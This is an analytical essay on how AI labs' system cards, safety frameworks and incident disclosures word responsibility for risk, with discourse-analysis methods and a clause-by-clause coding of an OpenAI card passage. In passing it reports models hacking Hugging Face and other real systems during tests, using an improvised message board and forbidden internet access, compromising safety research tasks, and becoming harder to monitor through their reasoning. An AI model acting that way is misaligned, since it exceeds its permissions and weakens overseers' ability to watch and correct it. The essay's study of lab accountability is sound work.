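# How AI labs' system cards and safety reports assign responsibility for risk through language

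## The documents, their readers and what responsibility means

Much of what the public knows about the dangers of the most capable AI models comes from the companies that build them, usually called frontier labs. The labs publish system cards when they release a model, safety frameworks that set out their standing rules, and incident disclosures when something goes wrong. People outside the labs use these documents to judge how large a risk is and who ought to deal with it, and they often have little evidence besides the wording.

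A lab can describe the same fact in different words. In July 2026 OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) wrote that certain safeguards "were intentionally not enabled" during the test. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stated that "we did not enable the same level of safeguards" as in the company's public systems.

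The July sentence is an agentless passive, meaning a passive clause that doesn't identify who acted. Readers learn that someone left the safeguards off on purpose, but they have to infer who. The August sentence identifies the actor as "we" and drops "intentionally", though the surrounding text still gives the purpose of the test. On the same day in August, the company published a third version in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Its grammatical subject is the models, which "did not have OpenAI's deployed cyber safeguards". This version describes the models as lacking safeguards, without mentioning that anyone left them off. All three sentences can be true together. What may an outsider conclude from their differences about who made the decision, who should have prevented the harm and who must now answer for it?

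### Three kinds of document

A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Some labs, including Google DeepMind, call it a model card. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes both system cards and Risk Reports. A Risk Report assesses all the company's models and safeguards together, while a system card covers one new model and how it changes that assessment. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single model, Anthropic (2026) explains that subject matter experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "ultimate determination" of how the model bears on the latest Risk Report. Outside evaluators contributed some results, but Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and made the decision to launch.

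Safety frameworks last longer than any one model. They set out which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. All three bodies are part of OpenAI. In May 2026 the company added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under this policy, severe harms include a single incident that a model materially contributes to and that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI uses both frameworks and warns that they may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers have to check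 both to know what the company has promised.

An incident disclosure is a lab's public account of something that went wrong with its models or systems. Its form is the least settled of the three. OpenAI's July account was a blog post with "OpenAI" as its only author, and the company added dated updates at the top as it learned more. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the company's understanding of events, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

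The documents draw on one another. In its card for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed one of its judgements to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" and referred readers to a Risk Report for the discussion. A lab's description of an incident can therefore affect the rating of the next model.

Readers of system cards and safety reports want different things from them. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, describes users who look for limits and conditions of use, policymakers and civil society researchers who want claims they can assess, safety researchers who compare test methods, journalists who need an account they can cite, and corporate customers who want assurance. None of these readers can see the records behind the text. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports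 that other AI executives publicly pressed OpenAI for details in the days after the July disclosure. The company promised a technical report without giving a date, and its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still running.

Whether a company has followed its own safety framework can depend on the meaning of a single phrase. Early in 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards its framework required. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording, which OpenAI had written itself, was "ambiguous".

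### From two pages to 319

The system card developed from the model card, a much shorter document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release every trained model with a "short (one to two page)" record of what the model was for, what it was not for, and how well it performed on different groups of people. They were worried about bias because researchers had shown that commercial face recognition made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and this was discovered only after companies had started using the systems. The paper included two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

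Under the proposal, the card would open by naming the person or organisation that developed the model, partly so that readers could infer conflicts of interest. The card's intended readers included people a model had affected, who might use it "to pursue remedies".

Practice fell short of this. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten published model cards with 26 guidelines on AI ethics and found that developers wrote mainly about capability and reliability and neglected explainability, user autonomy and fairness. The sample is small, but earlier studies had praised five of the ten cards, so they are probably better than typical model cards.

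Meta took a step towards the present form in 2022. Samadi recounts that the company published "system cards" because a product such as the Instagram feed combines many models with ranking rules and design choices, and a card for any one model misses most of that. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* followed in March 2023. OpenAI credited both model cards and system cards as inspiration and widened the subject to include usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. More than 50 experts had helped to probe the model. The company called the card "not comprehensive" and its examples "cherry picked". A LessWrong post, *GPT-4*, put the card's length at 60 pages.

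The purpose of the cards had changed along with their length. The kind of card Mitchell and colleagues proposed helps someone who did not build a model decide whether it suits a task. In the GPT-4 system card, which it wrote alone, OpenAI explained why it thought it could release a model with known dangers.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in 2025, had 124 pages. Its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 when it was released in June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, admits to skipping parts of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers topics ranging from biological weapons and cyberattacks to the model's own welfare. In one section, Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of Claude's alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as its developer intends.

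The added length has not made the claims easy to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest test results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal tools or on settings the company does not offer to the public. It also criticises Anthropic for reporting setbacks "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", including a finding by Britain's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula found comparable faults in the other labs' cards and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors on some points. Mitchell and colleagues had in mind a two-page document that a person with a grievance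 could read, but that person would now have to search three hundred pages for the relevant sentence.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose a washing machine hose bursts and the water ruins the ceiling of the flat below. The hose was responsible in the sense that it caused the damage. The caretaker was responsible for checking the hoses every year, and had found this one worn and asked for a replacement. The building manager put off buying it to save money, and so is to blame. The housing company that owns the building is accountable, which means it has to explain to the tenant downstairs what happened and pay for the ceiling.

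One of these senses can apply without the others because each has different conditions. Causing harm takes only a chain of events, so an object can do it. A duty to prevent harm, or forward-looking responsibility, exists before anything has gone wrong and even if nothing ever does. Blame requires someone who could have acted otherwise and had no good excuse. Accountability requires a named party, somebody to whom that party owes an explanation, and consequences. The housing company would owe the tenant an explanation even if all its employees had behaved well.

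OpenAI's posts about Hugging Face use "responsible" and "responsibility" in more than one of these ways. In August OpenAI referred to "the model primarily responsible for the Hugging Face incident", meaning the model that mainly caused it. The same post mentions "the leaders responsible" for detecting and responding to an earlier problem, meaning the people who had that duty. In a July update OpenAI wrote of "our responsibility to identify and prepare for risks", which is a duty of the whole company. None of the three phrases refers to blame or accountability. That does not show that OpenAI shirked either one, since a company can account for its conduct without using the word, and a long public explanation is part of doing so. But a reader could mistake "the model primarily responsible" for a statement about blame when it is about cause.

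Accountability has to rest with people or with a company, whatever an AI model did, because a model can't compensate a victim or appear before a parliamentary committee. Unlike a hose, a model can plan, and some of the models' written reasoning during the incident included the question of whether their actions were authorised. Philosophers may one day agree that such a system can deserve blame, but people or a company would still have to be accountable for what it did.

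### The problem of many hands

Responsibility is harder to assign in a large organisation than in the flooded building, where one could at least find the manager. In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each person had contributed, what they knew and how free they were to act differently, rather than blame whoever was at the top or everyone together. The person at the top may have known nothing, and blaming everyone together treats an official who could have stopped a bad decision like one who could not.

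Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea of many hands to software in her 1996 paper *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Many people had helped design, program, sell and operate it, and no one person was clearly accountable for the injuries. The paper also describes three other barriers to accountability. One is the habit of blaming the computer, which is easy to fall into when an AI model is the subject of a sentence.

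OpenAI's August post describes a small case of many hands, in which one team had information that the people responsible for acting on it lacked. In late May, an internal team saw an agent (a model acting on its own over many steps) using an improvised message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. When a related security incident arose on July 5, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or how much the agents' messages mattered.

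Formal procedures can make it easier or harder to tell who is responsible. Where one body recommends, another decides and a third oversees, each can blame the others after a bad decision. But where Anthropic gives the final determination to a Responsible Scaling Officer, outsiders at least know which office to ask. The August "we" identifies the company but no one within it. That may be enough for an injured customer, since the company is the party that can pay. But a regulator who wants to know whether the same mistake could happen again needs to know which team decided, and on what information.

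### What the study of wording can show

Discourse analysis is the systematic study of how texts present people, actions and power through wording and omission. An analyst chooses a set of texts, decides what to look for, such as clauses that leave out who acted, then marks and counts every case. The analyst might find a pattern, such as a lab writing "we" when it describes its tests and using the passive when it describes its failures. Anyone with the same texts and rules can repeat the count and dispute the finding.

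A single sentence supports much less. In the July post that has the agentless passive, OpenAI also wrote, "We estimate maximal cyber capabilities by running this evaluation without production classifiers". These classifiers are filters that stop a model from pursuing dangerous requests, and OpenAI plainly names itself as the party that ran the test without them. Quoting only the passive sentence would give a false impression of the post.

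Even a well-established pattern of wording doesn't show what the writers intended. The passive may have come from a lawyer's request, an engineer's habit, haste, or the paragraph's topic, since "safeguards" is the natural subject in a paragraph about safeguards. The text fits all of these explanations, and choosing among them would require drafts, emails or testimony. Whatever the intention, a sentence that names no actor doesn't tell readers who acted.

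Wording also cannot settle whether a model is safe, because a card can be frank about a dangerous model or evasive about a harmless one. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a close reading of eight release documents, Samadi (2026) sets that question aside at the start and examines how labs turn test results into claims. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, rated the alignment risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic corrected the summary to match on June 25. Before then, a careful reader could have caught the mismatch from the text alone, but would have needed Anthropic's test results and the expertise to judge them to find out which grade suited the model.

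## Choosing the texts and learning from earlier studies

The choice of corpus, meaning the set of texts to analyse, can determine a study's result. In *Competing visions of ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) searched for "ethics" and related words in what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. These words appeared in 16 of 424 articles on the company's website (3.8%) and in 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%). An analyst who collected only the articles would report that OpenAI hardly ever mentions ethics, and would miss that about one in six of its research publications mentions it.

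### Labs, document types and dates

The gap between those two figures probably has to do with readers and co-authors. Academic readers expect some mention of ethics, and outside co-authors helped write two of the three publications that use the word most. Document type should matter at least as much for how companies assign responsibility. Companies use blog posts to announce commitments, system cards to justify releases and incident disclosures to explain failures. A company may write "we" in a blog post and use the passive in an incident disclosure without having a general habit of hiding its role. An analyst who pools all three types and reports one percentage can't separate the effect of document type from that of the company.

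The choice of labs also affects the results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers models whose weights anyone can download. The safety vocabulary in their cards varies more with the developer than with the model's popularity or technical features, and popularity explains less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly developers document a model. An average over several labs may therefore describe none of them, so it is safer to report each lab separately. Wilfley and colleagues studied only OpenAI, which avoids averaging and makes it practical to follow changes over ten years, but can't show whether a habit is specific to OpenAI or common across the industry.

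Words change their meaning over a period that long. OpenAI's use of "policy" peaked in 2017 and 2018, fell, and rose again in 2023 and 2024. During the first peak it was mostly a technical term for the rule a trained system uses to choose its next action, while during the second it appeared in phrases such as "usage policy". Raw counts would make it look as if interest in the same topic had faded and returned, when the word's meaning had changed.

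Wilfley and colleagues caught this because they read the texts as well as counting words with software. Reading also showed them that the website article with the most mentions of "ethics" announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber contained the word. They conclude that OpenAI practises "ethics washing", which means using ethical language to improve its reputation. This charge is odd because OpenAI seldom uses the word "ethics". Their counts better support the conclusion that OpenAI built its public vocabulary around safety and risk. In 2024 its web articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times.

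Their software would not work for a study of who acts, because it removed common English words before counting. Standard lists of such words include "we", "by" and "was", which an analyst needs to find the actor in a sentence. The researchers also added "OpenAI" to the words to remove. Removing these words does no harm in a study of which topics come up.

### Shared responsibility and vague accountability

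In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) dealt with responsibility directly. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by the market share of their chatbots and left out Microsoft because its documents mostly addressed business customers. For each company, they searched Google for pages on the company's own site that contained any of seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They collected the top 25 results per company and screened out duplicates, broken pages, irrelevant marketing and anything by outside authors. Their corpus, complete by July 2025, has 75 documents.

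De read a random selection of the documents and drafted a list of codes, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", which she revised with Lima. The two then separately coded five more documents per company and revised the list again, repeating this step twice. De coded the full set alone, then went through it again for features of language such as metaphor. The team then compared the codes across documents and looked for omissions and other ways to read each passage.

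They found that the companies spread responsibility widely. OpenAI wrote of its own commitment to keeping AI safe. Anthropic wrote "We know we can't do this work alone" and invited researchers, policy experts and industry partners to help. Google asked governments and civil society for guidance, and its policy on prohibited uses passed part of the work to users. All of this is forward-looking responsibility, and the documents were vague about accountability for harms that had already happened. Google listed "responsible governance, accountability, and regulation" among the things it wanted to help shape, but did not make clear who would face consequences after a harm. Elsewhere it advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law.

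The other findings are consistent with this. The companies described safety as a process that never finishes, which leaves room for failures. They presented their own committees and experts as the natural managers of the risk, and they welcomed regulation as long as it was, in Anthropic's word, "surgical". They also compared AI to nuclear power stations and aircraft, industries that have outside inspectors.

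The main finding is limited because De and colleagues searched for pages containing "responsibility", so their corpus can't show how common talk of responsibility is in the companies' writing as a whole. The finding about accountability is stronger because "accountability" was also a search term, and pages selected partly for that word still didn't make clear who would answer for a harm. A defender of the companies could reply that many parties contribute to AI harms, which is fair given the problem of many hands. They could also say that contracts and courts settle who pays. This explains why a blog post might leave the matter out, but it doesn't help a reader who has only the blog post.

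The corpus consists of 38 updates (blog-style posts about policies and committees), 28 perspective pieces giving opinions, and 9 help or research documents. Updates and perspective pieces make up 88% of it, so the results may not hold for system cards. A card has to justify one release of one model, and some cards identify the officer who made the decision. An analysis of the cards themselves could show whether they are any clearer about who is responsible for harm.

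### Close readings of the cards

Samadi addressed that question much more closely, reading eight release documents: OpenAI's cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, Google DeepMind's model card and safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta's report on its Muse Spark model. Samadi traced each safety claim back to identify which version of the model the lab tested, what the test measured, what threshold made the result matter, what safeguard followed, what the residual risk was (the risk that a lab says remains after its safeguards), and who approved the release.

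The four companies' documents have different gaps in the reasoning from evidence to decision. OpenAI moved from vivid examples in 2023 to scorecards, which are quick to read but let people quote a label such as "medium" without the test behind it. In its Claude 4 card, Anthropic explained that it applied the stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. Google divided its case among a short model card, a longer report and a supplement on methods, so a reader who stops at the card misses most of the argument. Meta rated risk separately before and after safeguards. Samadi judged the Claude 4 and Muse Spark documents the strongest. For all four companies, outsiders lacked the internal records that link test results to approval, and most of the documents contained little about monitoring after release.

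Samadi worked alone and published no coding rules or counts, so another reader can dispute the judgements but can't repeat the procedure. But the method picks up relations between distant parts of a document that a count of clauses would miss, such as a threshold on one page and the decision it triggers on another.

In the doctoral dissertation *Coordinating Meaning with AI System Cards*, Cyrek (2026) studied cards from 2023 to 2025 using thematic analysis, which groups passages by recurring ideas. Cyrek found that developers share a vocabulary of risk that puts catastrophes first and leaves out broader social harms, such as the erosion of critical thinking. Cyrek also found that developers used "empiricism as a shield", borrowing the look of scientific papers and benchmark tests to win trust. The first finding has held up fairly well since. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 18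 pages on everyday harms, including child safety, self-harm and political bias, but no heading for critical thinking. The second finding is harder to assess, because a developer that fills a card with test results might be using them to win trust or might simply be reporting them. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the results support the conclusions.

All four studies use documents from before July 2026, so none of them covers the Hugging Face disclosure or those that followed it.

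### Sections and units

An analyst comparing labs has to decide whether to code whole documents or only corresponding sections. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card has 56 pages of general capability results and a 12-page chapter on cybersecurity. The capability pages consist largely of statements like "Mythos 5 achieved 95.5%", so a count over the whole card would find many clauses with the model as grammatical subject, nearly all of which report test scores and have no bearing on blame.

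Comparing one lab's cybersecurity pages with another's removes that distortion, but the pages may be hard to match. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documentation from five developers and found that xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, Meta emphasized environmental footprint and community governance, and OpenAI had the most extensive safety tests. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) adds that companies also use different metrics and risk categories. Samadi warns that OpenAI and Anthropic both write about "autonomy" but divide up the risks differently, so treating the labels as equivalent will "manufacture convergence". If one lab has no pages on a subject, the analyst should record that first, because a comparison of existing sections won't show it.

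The next choice is whether to code by clause, sentence or claim. Anthropic writes in its card, about chemical and biological weapons, "We believe these mitigations make catastrophic risk in this category low". The rest of the sentence adds that the risk is still not negligible and refers readers to a Risk Report for the reasons. An analyst who codes by clause finds two subjects, the company that believes and the mitigations that lower the risk. Coding by sentence requires picking one of them, so the total for "company as actor" depends on the rule for picking. An analyst who codes by claim finds a single claim, that the remaining risk is low, and notices that its support is in another document. Clauses suit questions about who acts, and claims suit questions about evidence. Sentences are the easiest to count, but a long one can contain several actors and claims.

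### One coder or several

A single coder can hold a 300-page card in mind and apply the rules in the same way throughout, but nobody else can tell whether the result reflects the text or the coder. With a second coder the analyst can measure agreement, though raw percentages flatter it. Suppose two people each go through the same 100 clauses and each marks 10 as agentless passives. They agree on 6 of those and on leaving 86 clauses unmarked, so they agree on 92 in all. But two people who each marked 10 clauses at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

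κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

That is only "fair" on the scale in UCSB Research Data Services' *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025). The rarer a feature is, the more the raw percentage misleads, and agentless passives about safety decisions may well be rare.

The coders must also work separately. Virginia Tech's teaching guide *Inter-Rater Reliability* says that an agreement figure is meaningful only if people coded the texts separately, before discussing them. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how sixty language models behave when users push them, agreement among the human coders rose from 0.46 to 0.79, on a scale similar to kappa, after adjudication of the disputed cases. The author concedes that the higher figure "largely measures the consistency of one person's rulings".

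Researchers disagree about whether interpretive work needs agreement figures. De and colleagues report none, and describe their readings as "situated", meaning that they depend on who is reading. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* warns that statistics from a single team risk "creating the illusion of rigor", because people who wrote the coding rules together tend to apply them alike. An agreement figure is worth having for a question as narrow as whether a clause identifies its actor, and the best second coder is someone who did not help write the rules.

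### Saving every version

Anthropic changed its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card twice within sixteen days of publication, but the cover still has the original date, June 9, 2026. The June 11 change was the larger one, because the company had replaced one of the safeguards the card described. The June 25 change only corrected the alignment risk from "low" to "very low."

Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a weblog, copied the original passage the day after release. In it, Anthropic wrote that it would make Fable 5 less effective when the model received requests for help with building advanced AI models, and that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected loudly. Anthropic apologised in a statement that Willison also quoted ("We made the wrong tradeoff"), and promised that flagged requests would visibly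 go to an older model instead.

In the change log at the front of the card, Anthropic says it "updated the behavior of these safeguards" and revised the descriptions to match. It also says it removed a footnote as "no longer relevant". It doesn't mention, either there or in the section that still discusses the first version, that users would not have known about the original safeguard. That section describes the old safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which few readers would take to mean secretly worse answers. Anyone who downloads the card today can learn that the safeguards changed, but needs Willison's copy to find out why people were angry.

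The replacement also affects an analyst's counts, because it changes the actor from the company to a piece of software. Anthropic originally wrote that "we've implemented new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness", but in the revised passage it wrote that "our classifiers narrowly target" this kind of work. Two analysts citing the card of June 9 could code the passage differently and both be correct, depending on which version they read.

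Anthropic at least keeps a log of changes. Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI had once filed its article "Planning for AGI and beyond" under "safety and alignment" and later under "safety" alone, which they discovered only through the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Researchers can catch such changes by saving each document on the day it appears, noting the date, and comparing it with a fresh download before publishing any results. Copies saved by other people can fill gaps. For example, one copy of Anthropic's card, stored on June 22, still has "low" in its summary.

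### Coding by language model

Because cards can run to hundreds of pages, researchers may be tempted to have a language model code them. In January 2026, the website xmousia published a discourse analysis, written by Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, of Anthropic's Claude 4 card. Gemini followed detailed instructions to look for metaphors that make the model seem human and for wording that hides who acted. According to the analysis's summary, 75% of explanations treat the model as an agent and 88% of cases obscure who acted.

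The 75% is 6 of 8 passages, and the 88% is 7 of 8. These percentages describe Gemini's selection and can't be extended to the whole card, because the instructions were to pick out the major metaphors in the text, not a random sample. Even in a random sample, 6 of 8 would be compatible with a true share from about 35% to 97%.

The coding is also inconsistent. One of the passages marked as hiding its actor begins "We also evaluated the model's willingness", which identifies Anthropic as the evaluator. In another passage, which says "we aim to detect", Gemini rated the actor as partly visible. Rating the first passage the same way would lower the 88% to 75%. The site names the model, lists the settings and cautions that the findings are interpretations. It also quotes the opening of an earlier run, in which Gemini called the card a "rhetorical fortress" before analysing any of it.

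Larger samples don't eliminate the risk of wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 text-coding tasks from published social science with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos lean further right than another's. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. For coding ideology or framing, the tasks most like an analysis of system cards, the rate exceeded 65% in some set-ups. A researcher could get a statistically significant result for almost any claim by trying a few models and rewording the instructions. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, false positives fell to around 10%, but even 1,000 human labels left the overall risk of a wrong conclusion at about 20%.

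Today's models are stronger than the ones in that study, and human coders are an imperfect standard for judging them. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five language models code 2,560 messages from teachers. The people's codes overlapped more with one another's (0.52 on average) than with the models' (0.30). Yet an expert who compared the codes without knowing their source preferred the human version 51.5% of the time and the machine version 48.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For some codes, the people had agreed on a reading that the expert rejected.

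Teachers' messages are very different from safety documents, and most of the strongest models come from companies whose system cards an analyst would want to code. The analyst could reasonably fix the instructions before seeing any results, have people code a random sample of clauses separately from the model, and give the disputed clauses to a third person who doesn't know which codes came from the model.

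## Finding who is said to act

Coders, whether people or language models, can only agree on who acts in a clause if they share rules for finding the actor. These rules start from the grammatical distinction between the Actor, who performs an action, and the Goal, which the action affects. In "Mr Bean tore his shorts", an example from the teaching page *Transitivity*, Mr Bean is the Actor and the shorts are the Goal. In the passive version, "his shorts were torn", the shorts are the grammatical subject but still the Goal, and the clause doesn't mention Mr Bean, although he still did the tearing.

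The terms in this section come from the linguist Michael Halliday, who analysed clauses by asking who does what to whom. Halliday and Matthiessen therefore distinguish Subject from Actor in *Halliday's Introduction to Functional Grammar*. A coder who looks only at the subject can mistake the thing acted on for the doer. The kind of verb also matters. A lab that writes "we implemented controls" is describing an action, and one that writes "we determined" is describing a judgement. "The safeguards include encryption" describes neither, so there is no missing actor to look for.

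Theo van Leeuwen, in *The representation of social actors*, starts with the people involved in an event and asks whether a text mentions them. His main example is a 1990 Australian newspaper article about immigration that cites surveys of public opinion but never identifies who ran them, so readers lose one way to dispute the results. Van Leeuwen calls this suppression, because the actor appears nowhere in the text. In backgrounding, the writer leaves the actor out of one clause but mentions them elsewhere, and readers can infer who it was "with reasonable (though never total) certainty".

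Some omissions are innocent because readers already know the missing detail or don't need it, but others are serious. Van Leeuwen recalls Tony Trew's study of how two newspapers covered disturbances in white-ruled Rhodesia in 1975. Police had opened fire and killed demonstrators, but the papers left the police out of their accounts.

### Five codes and their doubtful cases

The examples in the table below come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published on September 3 for the first model it had rated Critical for cyber capability.

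| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company named | The subject is "we", the lab's name, or a team or officer of the lab | "we assembled a fixed set" of attack prompts |
| Agentless passive | The verb is a form of "be" plus a past participle, with no "by" phrase, and adding "by someone" makes sense | "Safety performance was assessed" |
| Nominalisation | The subject is a noun for something people did, and a coder can turn it back into a clause that begins with "someone" | "improvements in robustness training helped" |
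| Document as actor | The subject is a text, and people did the thing in question by writing, approving or applying it | "Our Model Spec outlines the principles" |
| Model as actor | The subject is an AI model, by name or pronoun, and the verb is active | "Astra achieves high refusal rates" |

Each finite clause gets one code. A clause is finite if its verb shows tense or has a helper such as "might" or "could", so "we implemented controls" counts and "to address vulnerabilities" doesn't. Clauses that fit none of the five codes go under "other".

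Sometimes two codes seem to fit. In "GPT-6 Astra was trained on diverse datasets", the model is the subject, but OpenAI did the training. Coders should check for a passive first and look at the subject only if the verb is active. If a passive has a "by" phrase, they should code whoever follows "by" as the actor. OpenAI writes that attack prompts "were generated by attacker models", which counts as "model as actor". It adds that these models "were instructed" to attack older GPT models, which is an agentless passive because OpenAI leaves out who instructed them.

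Nouns probably cause the most disagreement. "Evaluation" and "deployment" refer to things people do, whereas a safeguard is usually something people have made. "Monitoring" is a nominalisation when it means the work of watching a model, and "other" when it means software that sends alerts. The subject of "Our evaluations indicate" is a nominalisation, since somebody evaluated the model and drew the conclusion.

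Action nouns also appear outside the subject position, and coders should list those separately. On September 22, OpenAI reported that "we revised the values" for a set of health tests to correct for "a misconfiguration". The subject "we" identifies OpenAI as making the correction, but the noun "misconfiguration" leaves out who made the mistake.

Van Leeuwen observes that making a document the actor, as in "the report noted", gives the statement an impersonal authority. This matters little when a table "reports" a percentage, but more when a policy "requires" something. Tools can also replace people as the actor. In his example, a mortar shell "slammed into Sarajevo's marketplace", and the sentence doesn't mention anyone firing it. The revised wording in Anthropic's Fable 5 card, "our classifiers narrowly target", has the same form. It belongs under "other", with a note that the subject is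 a tool.

Another way to leave out who acted is easy to miss because the verb is active. Van Leeuwen quotes a children's story in which "the door of the playhouse opened", and the reader can't be certain whether the teacher or the wind opened it. OpenAI writes in its card that Astra's monitorability "has decreased", meaning that people can learn less about what the model is doing by reading its written reasoning. This clause, which gives no cause for the change, also goes under "other" with a note.

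Each clause that makes the model the actor needs a note on what the model is said to have done, unless the clause only reports a score. In a few of these clauses, the model is the subject of a verb that describes work people did. One example is "The model continues to scale our GPT-Red approach." GPT-Red is an automated attacker that OpenAI uses in training. OpenAI's researchers scaled the approach, and the model, Astra, is the result.

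### The Astra passage, clause by clause

Section 3 of the card, "Internal Deployment of Astra", describes how OpenAI protected the model while using it internally. It has ten sentences and 22 finite clauses.

The actor in the first clause is a document: "our Preparedness Framework requires safeguards" even for internal use. In the next sentence, the company acts ("we implemented strict controls") to address weaknesses "that the incident brought to light", a clause whose subject is the Hugging Face incident. In the third sentence, the company is the subject of "We determined" and the implied subject of "further strengthened safeguards", while the model is the subject of "Astra might reach the Critical level".

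The middle paragraph opens with safeguards that "include" and "apply", monitoring that "pages humans", and humans "who can stop workloads" (jobs that run on the company's computers). OpenAI is the actor again in "We also instituted". In the next sentence, some workloads "were not compliant" with the safeguards and "were paused" until they "could be brought into compliance". "Were not compliant" is not a passive, although it looks like one, because "compliant" is an adjective and can't be followed by "by someone".

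In the last paragraph, "our experiences" of using Astra are said to have shaped the safeguards for the public release. This subject is a nominalisation, but "our" shows whose experiences they were. All but one of the remaining clauses have "we" as their subject.

| Code | Clauses | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Company named | 9 | "we" with implemented, determined, strengthened, instituted, are launching, use, continue, learn, plan |
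| Agentless passive | 2 | workloads "were paused"; they "could be brought into compliance" |
| Nominalisation | 1 | "our experiences" shaped the safeguards |
| Document as actor | 1 | the framework "requires" safeguards |
| Model as actor | 1 | Astra "might reach" the Critical level |
| Other | 8 | safeguards (4), the incident, monitoring, humans, workloads |
| Total | 22 | |

OpenAI identifies itself as the actor in 41% of the clauses, so the passage is not full of evasive passives. Coding the doubtful cases differently would not change this result much. Treating "monitoring" and "the incident" as nominalisations would raise the count for that code from one to three and leave the nine company clauses unchanged. Counting only main clauses would leave 13, six of them with "we", and would remove the only clause in which the model is the actor.

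All nine verbs with "we" as their subject describe OpenAI protecting, judging, learning or planning, and none describes a fault. The two clauses about faults don't use "we". In them, the weaknesses came to light through an incident, and the workloads "were not compliant". Two clauses are far too few to establish a habit, and in August OpenAI used "we" for running the Hugging Face test with weaker safeguards. An analyst could check in longer documents whether "we" appears more often with repairs than with faults.

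The omission that would interest a regulator most is in a clause the table puts under "other". If some workloads "were not compliant", somebody was running them without the required safeguards. Teams may have started the jobs before the safeguards existed, which would be unremarkable, or they may have ignored the rules. OpenAI doesn't state in this section how many workloads there were, who was running them or for how long. A search for passives would find the reassuring "were paused" but miss "were not compliant".

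Like the "we" in OpenAI's August post, "we determined" doesn't show who inside the company reached the judgement.

### A count of 366 abstracts

Coding hundreds of texts by hand is slow, so Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, used software to study how researchers write about generative AI in universities. Poudyal collected 11,175 records from four databases, removed duplicates and screened the remaining 8,734. This left 366 English titles and abstracts published between November 2022 and August 14, 2026, totaling about 91,000 words.

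Poudyal drew up word lists for five kinds of actor and eight kinds of verb. The software linked an actor to a verb when the actor came before the verb in the same sentence, with no more than six words between them. A phrase like "AI governance" didn't count as AI governing something.

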